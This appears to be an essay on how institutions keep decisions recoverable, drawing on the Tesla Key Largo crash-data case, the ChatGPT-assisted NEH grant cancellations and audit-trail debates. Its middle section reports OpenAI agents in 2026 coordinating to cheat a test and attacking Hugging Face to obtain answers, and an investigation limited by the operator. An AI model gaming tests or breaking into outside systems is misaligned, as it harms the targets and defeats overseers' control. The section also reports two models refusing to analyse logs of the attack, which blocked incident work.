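On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while the driver was looking for his phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car recorded a "collision snapshot", including video and data from its internal network. According to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied* (2025), the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla within about three minutes. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion.

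Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that about two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's control units to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. Tesla said for years that it did not have the snapshot. But the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the control units, and in 2024 the plaintiffs recovered them.

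Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what data it held. The hacker advising the plaintiffs objected, because starting it could trigger software updates that would destroy the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead, and within minutes he found the data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along, although an engineer from its Autopilot team testified that somebody had probably deleted the central copy.

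The recovered video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn the driver. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable and responsible for $243 million in damages. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering it. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page, updated in July, lists Tesla's appeal as pending.

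The missing snapshot's influence on the jury is hard to judge. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions the suspected deletion in connection with the punitive damages, but the jury also heard that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The snapshot survived only because the police kept the hardware. If Tesla simply could not find the file, as it maintains, a drill on one crash could have exposed the problem years before the trial.

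### Grants cancelled with ChatGPT's help

Ordinary office records can be enough to establish who made a decision. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had used ChatGPT to look for grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to the Authors Guild, which sued over the cancellations, an official submitted thousands of grant descriptions with the same prompt, which did not define DEI.

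The plaintiffs obtained the records from the government through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must disclose evidence. The American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* lists exhibits that include emails, a spreadsheet with notes by NEH staff, and transcripts of officials' sworn testimony. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) describes another spreadsheet that rated each grant's involvement with DEI as high, medium, low or not applicable.

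In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) found from this record that DOGE officials had decided which grants to end, without legal authority to do so. She also held that the cancellations were unconstitutional. She rejected the argument that ChatGPT was to blame for the choices, comparing it to a comedian's line, "The devil made me do it", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's article on the case. The AI-written reasons helped the plaintiffs because some were given for ending grants to projects with no apparent connection to the stated aim, such as one to transcribe Greek and Latin texts.

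The officials who used ChatGPT were still available to testify, so the plaintiffs' lawyers could ask them about anything the emails left out. The refused loan applicant may not have that advantage.

### Thousands of pages and six days

The escape of OpenAI's models from security tests in 2026 was a harder case because no human had chosen the individual steps. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board to try to cheat on a test. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers.

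OpenAI held the agents' transcripts and Hugging Face held the logs of the intrusion, so neither could see the whole incident alone. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI too. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that this was the incident it was already investigating, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

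Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs, two of Anthropic's models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A bank that plans to search its files with an AI model should include that step in a drill.

OpenAI then invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They had six days to review well over a thousand long transcripts and relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the activity. OpenAI also limited the period they could examine, which left out the first signs of trouble in May. The period began on 26 June according to Jackson and Ford, or on 7 July according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and ended on 13 July.

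One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" after they received a much more complete dataset near the end. This is a strong reason not to judge a case from whichever records arrive first. The researchers also never had access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents, so they could not re-run it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for outside investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved.

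OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders investigate, but a company that sets the dates of an investigation has much the same power as a bank that picks its own drill cases. Without an operator's cooperation, outsiders may learn very little. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page, which documents unusual agent activity seen on the internet, lists a case from October 2026 in which volunteers could describe an agent's newspaper searches but could not identify its model or operator.

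### Paperwork, or a shield against blame

A bank could pass every drill and still be unable to defend its decisions. Shabad (*The three-year test*, 2026) argues that an audit trail establishes what a system did, but not who understood it and accepted responsibility. Shabad proposes a tougher test, in which a senior manager must defend a three-year-old decision under hostile questioning, without documents or preparation.

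The warning about responsibility is sound, but the test is badly designed. People misremember their reasons, and a confident manager might pass the test by inventing better ones. Shabad's own example also supports keeping records. When the Danish financial regulator examined Danske Bank's money-laundering scandal, it found that the bank had documented its decisions so thinly that its directors could not answer several questions.

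Gao (2026), in *AI And Institutional Alzheimers*, makes a more precise objection. In Gao's example, an investment committee stores every prompt, every output and the model version, but six months later it can't establish who made the recommendation binding, which objections it overruled, or whether anyone may reopen the matter. Gao wants institutions to keep evidence on those points, not just more data. Gao runs a company in this field, but the objection doesn't depend on that, and a drill can be adapted to meet it.

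Once the file on application 48213 is complete, the reader could question the manager responsible for rule 12, with the file at hand. The reader could ask why the rule ignores an allowance that the employer hasn't confirmed, whether anybody at the bank objected when it adopted the rule, and what the bank would do if the employer's letter arrived tomorrow. If the manager can only read the record aloud, the bank has the problem that Shabad describes.

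Record-keeping can also protect an institution from scrutiny. A thick file lets a bank claim that it followed its procedure, and few applicants can afford to investigate further. Requiring more fields won't prevent this, since 18 of the 25 platform statements that Brandes examined gave no specific reason for applying the rule. The same file can be used against the institution that kept it, as happened to the government in the grants case, but the plaintiffs there had lawyers and a court order. An applicant with an €18,000 loan at stake needs the figures, the rule and instructions for requesting a second review without having to sue, and the auditor should check that the bank sends them.

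### Does any of this correct more errors?

Nobody appears to have tested whether making decisions recoverable leads institutions to correct more of their mistakes. Bouzoukas illustrates the proof drill with a hypothetical firm and reports no trials, so the drill's effect on record quality and the right time limit for it are both unknown. The survey by Chappidi and colleagues measured practitioners' opinions of record-keeping and did not count corrected decisions.

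Keeping the records behind a loan decision should help people find and correct mistakes, because a reviewer can't notice a misread payslip if the payslip is gone. But the reviewer may not look, the applicant may never complain, and a bank with an impressive file may be more reluctant to admit a mistake.

The hypothetical bank could test part of this with planted errors. It would prepare 200 test files, each containing a wrong refusal, and randomly assign half to reviewers with the full record and half to reviewers with a short one. If the full record raised the share of errors found from 50% to 70%, a test of that size would probably detect the difference. The bank would also need to mix in correct refusals, because otherwise reviewers who overturned every refusal would get a perfect score.

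Such a test would not show whether better records help real applicants to complain. To find out, several lenders could introduce full records in different branches at randomly chosen dates and compare how many refusals they later reverse. Reversals could fall because staff made fewer mistakes or because the lender became better at defending them. Independent reviewers would therefore have to decide a random sample of the refused applications again from the original documents, without seeing the lender's decision.
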